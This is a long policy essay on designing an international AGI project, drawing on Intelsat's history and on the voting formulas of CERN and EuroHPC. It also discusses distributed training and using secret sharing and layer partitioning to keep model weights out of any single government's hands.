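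The permanent agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT could no longer pass or veto a decision alone. Management of the system also passed from COMSAT to Intelsat's own staff, in a transition that lasted until 1979. This change may have mattered as much as the cap, because COMSAT had been able to draft a budget, recommend a contractor and then vote for its own proposals. Now staff who answered to all the members did the drafting, and American representatives had to persuade other countries to support what they wanted. Each country also had one vote in an assembly, which gave small states a voice, though votes on the board that supervised daily business still depended on shares.

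Forethought describes this as a trade in which the United States accepted less influence later in return for control of the early decisions. The Europeans accepted the interim terms because they expected to catch up in technology and bargain from a stronger position.

The two sides also fought over regional satellites. The permanent agreement let members build their own systems if these were technically compatible with Intelsat's and did it no significant economic harm. Intelsat would give an opinion, but members could ignore it. This permission was of limited use to Western Europe, which had no rocket that could launch such a satellite. Under American policy, set by the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), government agencies were not to help other countries develop satellites that would compete with Intelsat.

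In October 1970 the United States offered to launch a European regional satellite unless two thirds of Intelsat's members voted against it. Four months later it said two thirds would have to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members at the time, so the change raised the support a European project needed from 26 votes to 52.

France and West Germany had already asked NASA to launch Symphonie, their joint communications satellite. NASA agreed only on condition that the satellite remained experimental, and an American rocket launched it in 1974. By then European governments had approved their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Pelton traces Ariane to the hope of selling launches to Intelsat, but uncertainty over American rockets was another reason to build it. Farrell and Newman expect allies to respond to a chokepoint by building their own alternative. Within a decade, the United States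 no longer controlled Western launches.

### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union proposed a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with its allies in 1971, but it stayed very small. Most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so the country had less to gain from an international network. Intelsat instead lost its monopoly to competition from its own members and their companies.

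Canada launched a domestic communications satellite in 1972, and the United States did so in 1974. European and Arab countries set up regional systems in the following decade. From 1983 several American companies, including Orion and later PanAmSat, applied for permission to compete with Intelsat on transoceanic routes.

These companies saw an opportunity because callers had gained little from Intelsat's lower charges. Intelsat sold its capacity to national telephone companies and ministries, which were usually monopolies and also owned Intelsat. When the charge for a circuit fell, they could keep their own prices high and spend the difference on other services. Some poorer countries relied on expensive international calls to earn foreign currency. Large customers such as Bank of America lobbied for competition.

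In 1984 President Reagan allowed Intelsat's rivals to carry the private traffic of businesses, but not ordinary public telephone calls. Pelton explains in Quest that this restriction was hard to enforce. A company could connect its internal switchboard to both the public telephone network and a private satellite link, which let ordinary calls pass between them.

The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Cables were especially suited to busy routes, and during the 1990s Intelsat lost its traditional business of carrying calls between two fixed points. Its pricing rules made the loss worse, because Intelsat had to charge the same price for the same service everywhere. If it charged $8,000 a year for a circuit and a cable company offered one between New York and London for $5,000, Intelsat could match that price only by also charging $5,000 in countries without a cable, where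 customers would have kept paying $8,000. Uniform prices helped poor countries, but they meant that competition on a few rich routes reduced Intelsat's income everywhere.

The rich members therefore had less and less reason to keep the system going. They could buy capacity elsewhere, and the United States no longer needed satellites to compete with Moscow for influence. Intelsat transferred five satellites to a new competitor in 1998 and became a private company in 2001. It merged with PanAmSat in 2006 and later went bankrupt because of debts its private owners had taken on. SES, a Luxembourg rival, bought it in July 2025.

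### How far the precedent applies to AI

Forethought draws two main conclusions from this history. The first is that several governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together. One success is enough to establish that, though it doesn't show how often such projects succeed. European governments also formed a joint organisation to build a rocket in those years, but cancelled its main launcher in 1973 after repeated failures.

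The second conclusion is that both the United States and its allies did better than if Washington had acted alone. The allies clearly gained, since they had no rockets or comparable satellites and received votes, returns on their investment and technical information. The American gain is harder to measure because it depends on what AT&T would have built otherwise and on how much goodwill the joint system won. Forethought shows that American officials expected such benefits and that many developing countries joined, but it cannot separate Intelsat's contribution to American influence from that of films, trade or aid.

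Forethought also lists four differences between AGI and satellites, one of which is the size of the benefits. It compares a satellite communications market of about $23 billion a year with an AI market of more than $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. Forethought thinks this would make agreement easier, because even a small share would be valuable enough to attract allies. But larger benefits also give the leading country more reason to keep control. This probably weakens the analogy, since no project of this kind can start unless the leader agrees to share.

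Military uses weaken the comparison more clearly. Governments could separate civilian satellites from military ones by building two systems, as the United States did. But an AI model that finds flaws in software for a bank can also find them for an attacker, so building a separate military model would not make the shared one harmless. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few trusted countries, perhaps the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That might make a project possible, but it would give up the wide membership that made Intelsat attractive to Washington. In June 2026, an American order denied Fable 5 to all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, which suggests that security concerns can quickly override sharing.

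Governments were also far more involved in satellites than they are in AI. Congress had created COMSAT to develop satellite communications, and the American government controlled every rocket the company could use. Private companies now own most AI chips and build the frontier models. The American government can order them to withhold a product, but it would need new laws or a lot of money to make them build one for a group of governments. This makes an Intelsat for AI harder to start, though Forethought expects governments to become more involved as AI's costs and military importance grow.

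The last difference is that the United States needs its allies more now. It depends on TSMC in Taiwan for chips and on ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that make them. In the 1960s the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival satellite system and concluded that they could not. Today's allies could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, which should help them get better terms.

The allies' leverage could also slow the negotiations, since Intelsat's founders agreed in two years partly because the Europeans had so little to bargain with. Forethought notes that this leverage could shrink if the United States builds its own chip industry or accumulates enough chips. Allies who expect that have reason to insist on permanent votes and shares at the start. An interim agreement suited the Europeans better in 1964 because they expected their position to improve with time.

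## Ownership shares and voting in a joint AI project

Intelsat used one number, the quota, to set each member's share of the costs, the property and the votes. A joint AI project could set the three separately. Capital is the money that members put in. Equity is a share of ownership, which entitles its holder to part of the profit and, if the project closes, part of the proceeds from selling its assets. Members vote on what the project does. In an ordinary company, capital buys equity and equity carries votes. A treaty can separate them by giving equity to a state that has paid nothing, selling equity without votes, or giving equal votes to members that pay very different amounts.

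A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three states own a data centre and hold 45%, 45% and 10% of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, any two can pass a proposal, so the state with 10% is as powerful as the others. If decisions need two thirds of the votes, the two large states must agree and the small state's vote never matters. If one state holds 51% under a simple majority rule, it can pass any proposal alone. It therefore helps to compare voting formulas by working out which groups of members can pass or block a decision.

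Many proposals for joint AI projects do not specify how ownership shares and votes would be divided. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage sketches a "CERN for AI" that would pool the resources of many countries and companies, but he lists how it would make decisions among the details his definition does not settle.

### MacAskill's nine founders

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out a much more specific plan, with a draft treaty. He published it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. He wants a design ready in case political opinion suddenly turns in favour of a joint project.

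The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later, though Taiwan could join later too, under the name Chinese Taipei. He concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks a wider one may not be feasible.

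Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval. This limit is only slightly above the highest estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. Countries outside the project that kept to the same limit and did not attack its members would be "in good standing" and would receive some equity for free.

| Holders | Equity | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
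| United States | 52% | Investment |
| Eight other founders | 15% together | Investment |
| Countries in good standing | 10% together | Free, half in equal shares and half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% together | Purchase in stages |

The countries in good standing pay nothing, so the investors have to cover their part too. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that sum and every investor paid the same price per share, the United States would pay about $578 billion for its 52%, and the eight other founders would pay about $167 billion for their 15%.

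### Who could pass or block a decision

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them even if every other country voted against it.

Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Under the draft treaty, these decisions include choosing the AI company to do the work, setting limits on the "model spec" (the document describing how a model should behave), deploying a model, releasing its weights, excluding a willing member, and amending or enforcing the treaty.

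If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52% of the votes and would need another 14.7% to reach two thirds. The other eight founders would have 15%, so all nine together would barely reach two thirds, with 67%. The United States could also get there with the votes of later investors alone. The rest of the world would have only 48%, so it couldn't pass anything without the United States.

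The second test, the count of founders, gives the allies their power because any four founders can block a major decision, however little they own. Four founders with average holdings would together have 7.5% of the votes, far too few to block anything by votes alone.

Counting founders equally, rather than by ownership share, matters a lot to a small state such as New Zealand. Its economy is less than a fiftieth of the eight allies' combined, so it would own less than 0.3% of the project if the allies divided their 15% by economic size. It would still count as one of nine founders. But it would have no seat on the project's board, which would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment, and the plan doesn't explain how a founder without a seat would give its agreement.

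The draft treaty also leaves out the count of founders and requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision. If governments signed it as drafted, the United States and the later investors, who would together hold 75% of the votes, could release a model's weights even if all eight other founders objected.

### Shares that carry no vote

Companies could buy non-voting equity in MacAskill's project. He includes them to raise more capital and make the plan more acceptable to the private sector. The draft treaty does not specify whether their shares would still count toward the total when members calculate a two-thirds majority.

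Suppose that companies bought the whole 23% on sale and their shares did not count toward the voting total. Then 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%. That is just above two thirds, so the United States could make even major decisions without anyone else's votes.

If the companies' shares stayed in the total, the effect would be the opposite, because shares that can't vote in favour work like votes against. The United States and all the countries in good standing would have 62% between them, less than two thirds, so the eight other founders could block any major decision by voting together. The treaty doesn't say whether the companies' shares count towards the total, so selling shares to companies could strengthen either side.

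It is also unclear whether the countries in good standing would have votes. The draft treaty makes votes proportional to equity, which suggests that their 10% would carry votes. But it lists influence over decisions only among the benefits of membership, and many of these countries would not be members. The table shows the American share of the votes under each reading.

| Shares left out of the total | American share of the votes |
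|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% |
| The 23% for later investors | 67.5% |
| Both | 77.6% |

The United States could pass two thirds of the votes even if no company bought a share. The project would sell the 23% in stages, so those shares would start unsold and carry no votes. Unless the treaty counted unsold shares in the total, the United States would start with at least 67.5% of the votes. Only the count of founders would then stop it from choosing the AI company and setting the limits on the model spec before any outside investor had a say.

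The timing of the sale is not on the list of major decisions either, so a simple majority could apparently delay it. To bring the American share below two thirds, other countries would have to buy a little more than one of the 23 percentage points on sale, or a little more than 11 if the countries in good standing had no votes.

### An alliance without votes

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and leading Western companies build frontier models together. He considers requiring every member's consent, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes partly by contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. He expects the United States to dislike all three, because each risks either deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions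 itself and notify or consult the others.

Allies would still have what the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit". They could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later, and withdraw if the project ignored them. Belfield thinks the threat of withdrawal would keep American decisions close to what most participants could accept.

His model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. The American company Lockheed Martin led the work, and allies including Britain, Canada and the Netherlands shared the cost. The programme sorted its participants into three tiers. A country's tier reflected its financial contribution, how much technology it received, whether its companies could bid for contracts, and how early it would get the aircraft. Participants therefore paid for work and a place in the delivery order, but not for voting rights. The programme became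 notorious for delays and overspending.

On ordinary matters, an ally would have no more formal power under MacAskill's plan than under Belfield's, since a holder of 52% of the votes can outvote everyone else. The plans differ on major decisions, which MacAskill would let four founders block.

Exit also becomes less useful as a project goes on. Belfield would put the data centres in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. An ally that left after five years could stop paying, but the chips it had helped to buy would stay in the United States. A treaty could soften this by letting former members keep some rights. At EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, countries that left after helping to fund its early machines keep their votes on decisions about those machines.

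### One vote per state at CERN

Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), every member has one vote in the governing Council, while contributions depend on national income. According to CERN's scale of contributions for 2026, Germany pays 20.4% of the total (about 252 million Swiss francs) and Estonia pays 0.17% (about 2 million). Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each has one of the Council's 25 votes.

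The Council takes routine decisions by a simple majority of the members voting. Starting a new programme or appointing a Director-General needs the votes of two thirds of all members. Admitting a new member or amending the convention needs the votes of every member, so Estonia alone can block either. Beyond a basic minimum, members can choose which programmes to join, and they pay only for those and generally vote only on those.

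CERN has added some protection for the states that pay most. Its Finance Committee can recommend an annual budget only with the support of two thirds of the states voting. The supporting states must also pay at least 70% of the contributions of those present and 51% of all contributions (CERN, 2022). If all 25 members attend, states that together pay more than 30% can block the budget. Germany can't do so alone, but it can with Britain, France or Italy.

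Small states can also block the budget. A two-thirds majority of 25 states is 17, so nine opponents are enough. The nine smallest contributors together pay only 5.8% of the total.

The Finance Committee only advises the Council on the budget. CERN's *Draft Council Resolution on an Additional Double Majority Procedure* notes that the Council can reject the committee's recommendations but had never done so. The draft proposed a contribution test for more of the committee's decisions, partly because CERN expected to admit more members. Intelsat had no such adjustment for newcomers, and its European founders became less able to block decisions as it grew.

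CERN's budget rule closely resembles MacAskill's rule for major decisions. Both set a threshold based on money and require a minimum number of states to agree, which would be six if there were nine founders. But CERN applies its rule to the budget every year, whereas MacAskill would let the United States set the budget alone.

Large members can tolerate CERN's equal votes partly because they risk little if they are outvoted. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. A state that loses a vote may have to pay for an experiment it didn't want, but no rival gains a weapon. In an AI project, a vote to release a model's weights could give the model's capabilities to every country, including hostile ones. The United States is unlikely to accept one vote in nine on such a decision, particularly if it has paid more than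 half the cost.

### Shared control at EuroHPC

Governments already own computing facilities together through EuroHPC. Its founding law, which the European Union adopted in 2021, lists the Union, its 27 countries, Norway and Iceland as members. A few other countries may join under certain conditions.

EuroHPC owns its most powerful supercomputers, and the Union pays up to half the cost of buying and running them. The country that hosts the machine, or a group of countries, pays the rest. Computing time is divided in proportion to funding, so the Union gets at most half of it and the other funders get the remainder. After at least five years, EuroHPC may transfer a machine to its host, which then pays for the machine's remaining value.

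The European Union always has 50% of the votes on EuroHPC's board. The states share the other 50%, and each state's portion depends on the subject of the vote.

| Decision | How the states' votes count | Support needed |
|---|---|---|
| Administration and new members | Equally | The Union and at least half of the states |
| Plans to buy supercomputers and the choice of hosts | Equally and by population, EU countries only | The Union and 55% of EU countries, with 65% of their population |
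| Tenders for a particular machine, or its sale | By contribution to that machine | 75% of all votes |

The Union can block any decision but needs other members' votes to pass one. Even the sale of a machine requires half of the states' votes in addition to the Union's 50%. This is the main difference from MacAskill's formula, under which the United States would have only a slightly larger share, 52% of the votes, but could take ordinary decisions alone.

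EuroHPC's member states have equal votes on administrative matters, such as admitting a member or appointing a director, so Malta's vote counts as much as Germany's. But a state that paid nothing towards a supercomputer has no vote on its sale. Private members, which are industry associations, had to arrange contributions worth at least €900 million, but they have no votes, and their representatives attend board meetings as observers.

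The law also requires EuroHPC to include absent members' votes in the total when it votes on its administration or on a particular machine, a point that MacAskill's draft leaves open. Staying away therefore has the same effect as voting no, and no member can gain a majority just because others are absent.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (January 2026) adapted these rules for "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running the biggest models. The Union may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and one or more states must at least match its payment. A consortium, which will usually include companies, pays the rest and all the running costs. If the Union and the states each paid 17%, the consortium would pay 66% of the capital cost.

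The consortium would run the gigafactory, but a body representing the Commission and the paying states would have to approve a few important steps in advance. These include a change in who ultimately controls the facility, moving critical equipment outside the EU, and contracts with foreign users that raise security concerns. Governments that paid a third of the capital could therefore block a sale by the partners that paid two thirds. The approach might also suit countries that can't afford a majority stake in a frontier data centre, if companies will invest on those terms.

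The next table compares what the four formulas offer the largest payer and the smallest member.

| Formula | Largest payer | Smallest member |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The United States decides ordinary matters alone and can block everything | A small founder is one of nine on major decisions and needs three others to block |
| Belfield | The United States decides everything | An ally can object or leave |
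| CERN | Germany has one vote in 25 and needs at least one other large payer to block the budget by contributions | Estonia has one vote in 25 and can alone block new members and treaty changes |
| EuroHPC | The Union can block everything but pass nothing alone | A small state has an equal vote on administration but none on the sale of a machine it did not help to fund |

### Could the United States ignore its partners?

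An ally that paid billions for a small stake in MacAskill's project might find that the majority holder ignored it. MacAskill's first reply is that the United States dominates AI and would probably refuse to join with less than a majority, so the allies should compare a minority share with no share at all.

That comparison leaves out what the allies would give up. Besides their money, they would lose the right to train their own frontier models without permission. That would make it harder for them to threaten to build a rival if the United States treated them badly, though the loss may seem small to countries that are far from building such models.

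MacAskill also points to the limits on major decisions. He wants to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Yet in explaining why the US might agree, he writes that "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". That fits his goal only if the list of major decisions covers nearly all the dangerous ones.

The list covers several of them. For example, limits on the model spec could forbid an AI that is loyal to one country or person. The project's safety policy for developing AI would also need a two-thirds vote. But the budget, the staff and the start of a training run are not on the list, so the United States could decide them alone if the safety policy allowed. It is also unclear whether "deploying" a model includes using it within the project. If not, the United States could use the project's models to design more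 powerful successors without needing its partners' consent to deploy them.

A more basic flaw in enforcement is that the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any action against itself, because enforcement counts as a major decision. The draft does not require a member accused of breaking the treaty to abstain.

Votes would not help if the American government openly broke the rules. It could seize the data centres on its territory or give orders to the company running the project, much as it ordered Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from foreigners. MacAskill proposes a technical remedy in which the founders would keep off-switches for the data centres and hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights.

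He argues that allies could use their leverage before they sign. As a coalition, they could threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or stop their citizens from working on it. Since his terms would require little of the United States, he thinks these threats might not have to be very credible. Belfield also sees leverage in the allies' chips, energy and skilled workers, but doubts that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would risk a rival project while they depend on American protection against China.

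The allies would give up part of this leverage by signing, because a guaranteed supply of chips is one of the reasons MacAskill gives for the United States to join. They would keep some of it, since the project would need new chips for each generation of models and a supplier could still refuse to deliver them.

Writing the count of founders into the treaty would matter more to the eight allies than a larger stake. If they bought another five percentage points of the equity on sale, they would still lose every ordinary vote to the United States. Cutting the American share from 52% to 49% would have more effect, because the United States would then need at least one partner for each decision, though it could probably find one among the smaller investors.

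### Interim terms

MacAskill's draft treaty is an interim agreement. Members would have to settle permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could rule on whether a system counted as AGI.

There is a good case for starting with temporary terms. A small group can agree on them quickly, and nobody yet knows how much AGI will be worth or how dangerous it will be. States may also accept terms for ten years that they would reject if they were permanent. The United States could try out limits on its power, and its allies could accept a small share of the votes in the hope of a larger one later. This worked at Intelsat, where the permanent agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40%.

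Intelsat's permanent terms took effect about three years later than planned, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. MacAskill's draft sets a deadline but doesn't specify what happens if the members miss it. Presumably the interim terms would continue, and since the United States could block any amendment, it would lose nothing by letting the negotiations fail.

The delay would matter far more with AGI than it did with satellites. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice, if its developers can make the AGI do what they intend. Someone has to decide which instructions the AGI follows and settle unclear cases, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. Whoever controlled the board's votes when AGI arrived could therefore have lasting control over the world's most powerful technology,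 and five years later the other members might have no bargaining power left.

The argument depends on one project getting far enough ahead that its board's decisions bind everyone else. If several developers reached AGI at about the same time, the allies could turn to another supplier and the interim terms would matter less. But MacAskill's project is meant to have a monopoly, at least for a time, so its founders should plan for the more dangerous case, in which the allies have no other supplier.

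The treaty could count the negotiating deadline from the date it takes effect rather than from the arrival of AGI. The members would then negotiate while the project still needed the allies' chips and money. The treaty could also penalize delay. For instance, the American share of the votes might fall to 40% at the deadline unless the members had agreed on something else. That would give Washington a reason to finish the talks, though it might refuse to sign a treaty with such a clause.

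## Data centres, network links and locks held by several governments

To stop a host state from taking over a joint AI project, the smaller partners would need a way to disable the chips or keep the model unreadable when enough of them object. Whether engineers can build this depends on where the chips are, how the sites exchange data and who holds the keys.

### One campus or many

The largest training runs may need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports another Epoch AI projection that the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

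Companies prefer to put all of this on one campus. Each long-distance link adds a point of failure, each extra site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and some training methods exchange so much data that they only work inside a single data centre. But few places can supply enough power. American grid operators take more than 55 months to process a request to connect 200 megawatts or more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* therefore concludes that companies will build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and spread projects of more than 10 gigawatts over several.

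Governments also have a political reason to spread the chips, since no host can seize chips in another country. MacAskill's plan for Forethought would put half of the computing capacity in the United States and the rest in the other eight founding states. If the project drew 9 gigawatts, those eight would host 4.5 gigawatts between them, or about 560 megawatts each. That is less than half of what the computers at Colossus 2 in Memphis draw, so most of the eight could probably find the power. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, suggests a few core facilities for a project without the United States or China. Members would train a model together and then run it on their own machines in their own countries.

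MacAskill suggests that governments secure enough chips by committing years ahead to buy a very large number. Nvidia and TSMC could then expand production with less risk of unsold chips.

A contractor would develop the models. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates, and all three are American or have an American owner. The contractor's engineers would need deep access to the machines at every site, so American orders to the company could affect the allies' sites too. The allies could hire local operators to control the power, doors and administrator accounts at their own sites. An order from Washington could then stop the contractor's work but could not by itself hand over the allies' half of the machines.

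### What distance costs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) uses "distributed training" for a training run that one coordinator spreads across distant sites. A treaty project would work this way. In the simplest method, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the data. Each site calculates a change to the weights, then the sites exchange and average these changes, and all apply the average before continuing.

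The exchange is large because it includes a number for every weight. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, produces an update of 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it over a link of 1 terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If the sites compute for only five seconds between exchanges and wait for each exchange to finish, they spend about three quarters of their time waiting.

Epoch AI designed a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States that would together train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites would be next to gas power plants with spare capacity and draw 10 gigawatts in total, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable would connect them. They would compute for about five seconds between exchanges of data. Epoch AI wanted each exchange to take less than a quarter of a second, so that the exchanges would add at most five days to a 100-day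 run.

The distance adds little delay, because a signal travels 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds. Capacity is harder to provide, because each link would have to carry 6,000 terabits per second, 30 times as much as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

That estimate is for cables buried along American highways, but a project with sites in Europe and Asia needs cables that cross oceans. Sending an update for the 72-trillion-parameter model would use the entire capacity of the MAREA cable for almost six seconds, which is longer than the computing between exchanges takes. With a trillion parameters, the exchange would take less than a tenth of a second if the project had the whole cable to itself. An intercontinental project therefore has to lay a lot of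 new undersea cable or send much less data.

### Training with fewer exchanges

A method called DiLoCo reduces how often the sites exchange data. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, perhaps 500, and then sends the total change in its weights since the last exchange. A coordinator averages these changes and returns a new common version. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send about one five-hundredth as much data as they would if they exchanged after every step.

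The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so their average is a little worse than the model that constant communication would have produced. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports, based on earlier experiments, that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. On that estimate, a nine-state project with one site per member might lose the benefit of about a third of its chips.

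More recent results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested a version from Google in which the coordinator doesn't wait for slow or broken sites. With eight groups of chips, this version matched the quality of standard training in models with up to 9 billion parameters. The paper also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds overall. The new method spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for a standard method that can carry on with fewer chips.

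Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide (Douillard, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). In a simulation with eight sites, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for standard training. It can also combine older and newer chips in one run, which would help a project whose members receive their chips at different times.

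The sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections with up to 20 contributors at a time, most of whom they did not know. Of every 4,096 changes, a contributor sent only the 64 largest and saved the rest to add to later updates. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, or about 0.22 bits per parameter of the model. At that rate, the trillion-parameter update shrinks from 16 terabits to 0.22 and crosses the same 1-terabit link in about a fifth of a second. The contributors exchanged data for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

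The finished model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. By the usual rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter for each piece of training text), the run used roughly 1/2,000 of the compute in the highest estimate for GPT-6 Astra. These experiments therefore show that long-distance training works for small and medium-sized models, but it is still uncertain how much quality a frontier model would lose if trained this way. The newsletter Data Center Richness predicts that the largest models will keep needing giant purpose-built sites.

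The same methods could help outsiders evade a treaty that limits training elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that a network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's could train a model with 3 × 10^27 calculations, three times MacAskill's limit, without any large data centre for inspectors to find. But Epoch AI does not expect such networks to match the leading companies' compute this decade.

The choice of training method also determines who could steal the model, which matters when the governments involved distrust each other. With DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the weights, so in a network of nine sites, any of the nine hosts could steal them. The coordinator runs on a few ordinary processors, but it also holds the current version of the model, so its location needs the same protection. If one site goes offline, the others continue training. This keeps the run going if a host seizes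 its site, but it also means that a government cannot stop a dangerous run by switching off the machines on its own territory. In Google's experiments, the coordinator needed only one working site to proceed. A treaty could raise that number to six of nine, if the members can make sure that nobody changes the software.

### A key in nine parts

The founders in MacAskill's plan could decrypt the model weights only if two thirds of them combined their parts of the key. In 1979, Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* showed how to divide a secret so that any group of a chosen size can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The weights take up terabytes, so the project could encrypt them with a short key, give every member a copy of the encrypted file and divide only the key.

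A small example shows how the method works. Suppose that the key is the number 7 and that any two of three governments should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random number, here 5, and uses it as the slope of a line, f(x) = 7 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The shares are

- f(1) = 12, which leaves 1
- f(2) = 17, which leaves 6
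- f(3) = 22, which leaves 0

The key is the height of the line at x = 0. Two points determine a line, so any two governments can find the key. The holders of the first two shares, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 6, subtract 1 from 6 to get the slope, 5. They then subtract the slope from f(1) to get 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. A government with only the first share can't narrow down the possibilities, because for every key from 0 to 10, exactly one slope makes f(1) equal 1.

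For a six-of-nine rule, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients instead of one. It takes six points to determine such a curve. A real system would replace 11 with a prime number nearly 80 digits long, so that nobody could find the key by trying every possibility. Any four founders could keep the weights locked by withholding their shares, and the group could still recover the key after losing three shares in a fire or a coup.

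Under MacAskill's voting rule, the allies cannot release the weights without the United States, but this lock treats all nine shares alike, so any six allies could open it on their own. The United States would hardly accept that. The project could instead encrypt the weights twice. The United States would hold one key alone, and the eight allies would divide the other so that any five of them could recover it. Decrypting the weights would then require at least six founders, including the United States.

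Secret sharing protects a key only if nobody has seen the whole key. A contractor that creates the key and distributes the shares can keep a copy, so the governments should generate the key jointly. They also have to guard their shares from each other. With the simple six-of-nine lock, an American intelligence agency would need to steal or otherwise obtain five shares in addition to the American one, and four of the eight allies are Five Eyes partners that already exchange secrets with it.

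Control over an important internet key is already divided in a similar way. The internet's address system depends on a master key that lets computers check that addresses are genuine. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires seven officers from separate organisations, none of them affiliated with the bodies that run the system. Another group holds shares for recovering the key, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists members from Trinidad and Tobago and the United States. They are private individuals, however. An earlier plan, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have divided the key among several operators instead. Dividing the key to a popular AI model would also be harder, because the model's weights have to be available at all times.

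### Running a model without revealing it

A chip cannot calculate with weights under ordinary encryption, so the weights have to be readable somewhere in the machine whenever the project trains a model or answers a user's question. A six-of-nine lock therefore protects stored copies and backups well, but it does little to protect the copy in use, which is the one a host state would target.

One remedy is to decrypt the weights only in a protected part of the chip that the machine's owner cannot read. Nvidia's H100 has such a part, and it can also prove to an outsider which software is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that this protection did not yet cover workloads spread over several chips, but it relied on an older source, which said Nvidia planned to add the feature in its next generation. The more lasting problem is that designers of these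 systems generally do not try to resist sophisticated physical attacks. They built the protection for cloud customers who worry about other customers or a curious administrator, whereas a host state could take the chip to a laboratory and attack it there.

Another remedy could be to give each site only some of the model's layers, the successive steps through which data passes, so that no country ever has the whole model. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) developed such a system in *Unextractable Protocol Models* for groups of strangers who train a model together. To stop a thief from collecting every layer by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names, the system keeps changing the layers in ways that cancel out.

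Suppose one site multiplies its input by 3 and the next multiplies the result by 4, which gives 12 times the input. The sites agree on a random number, say 2. The first site doubles its multiplier to 6 and the second halves its own to 2, so together they still multiply by 12. But a thief who copied the first site's multiplier before the change (3) and the second site's after it (2) has a model that multiplies by 6. The real system does the same with large matrices. When the sites changed them every 30 seconds, answers took 3% longer. Repairing mismatched stolen layers took at least 60% as much training text as training a model from scratch.

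Long and colleagues tested models with only about half a billion and one billion parameters, and they assumed an attacker controls a small fraction of the machines. But the United States, with half of the project's chips, could hold half of the layers. It might then try to train the missing half, using the complete model's answers as a guide.

Long distances would also make a divided model slow to use. A model normally produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer. If the sites formed a loop of cable 20,000 kilometres long, the signal would take about a tenth of a second to travel around it for each token. This would add more than two minutes to a thousand-word answer, which a model in one place may produce in only ten seconds. Governments might accept that delay for their most dangerous models, but would be unlikely to accept it for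 a commercial service.

### Off-switches

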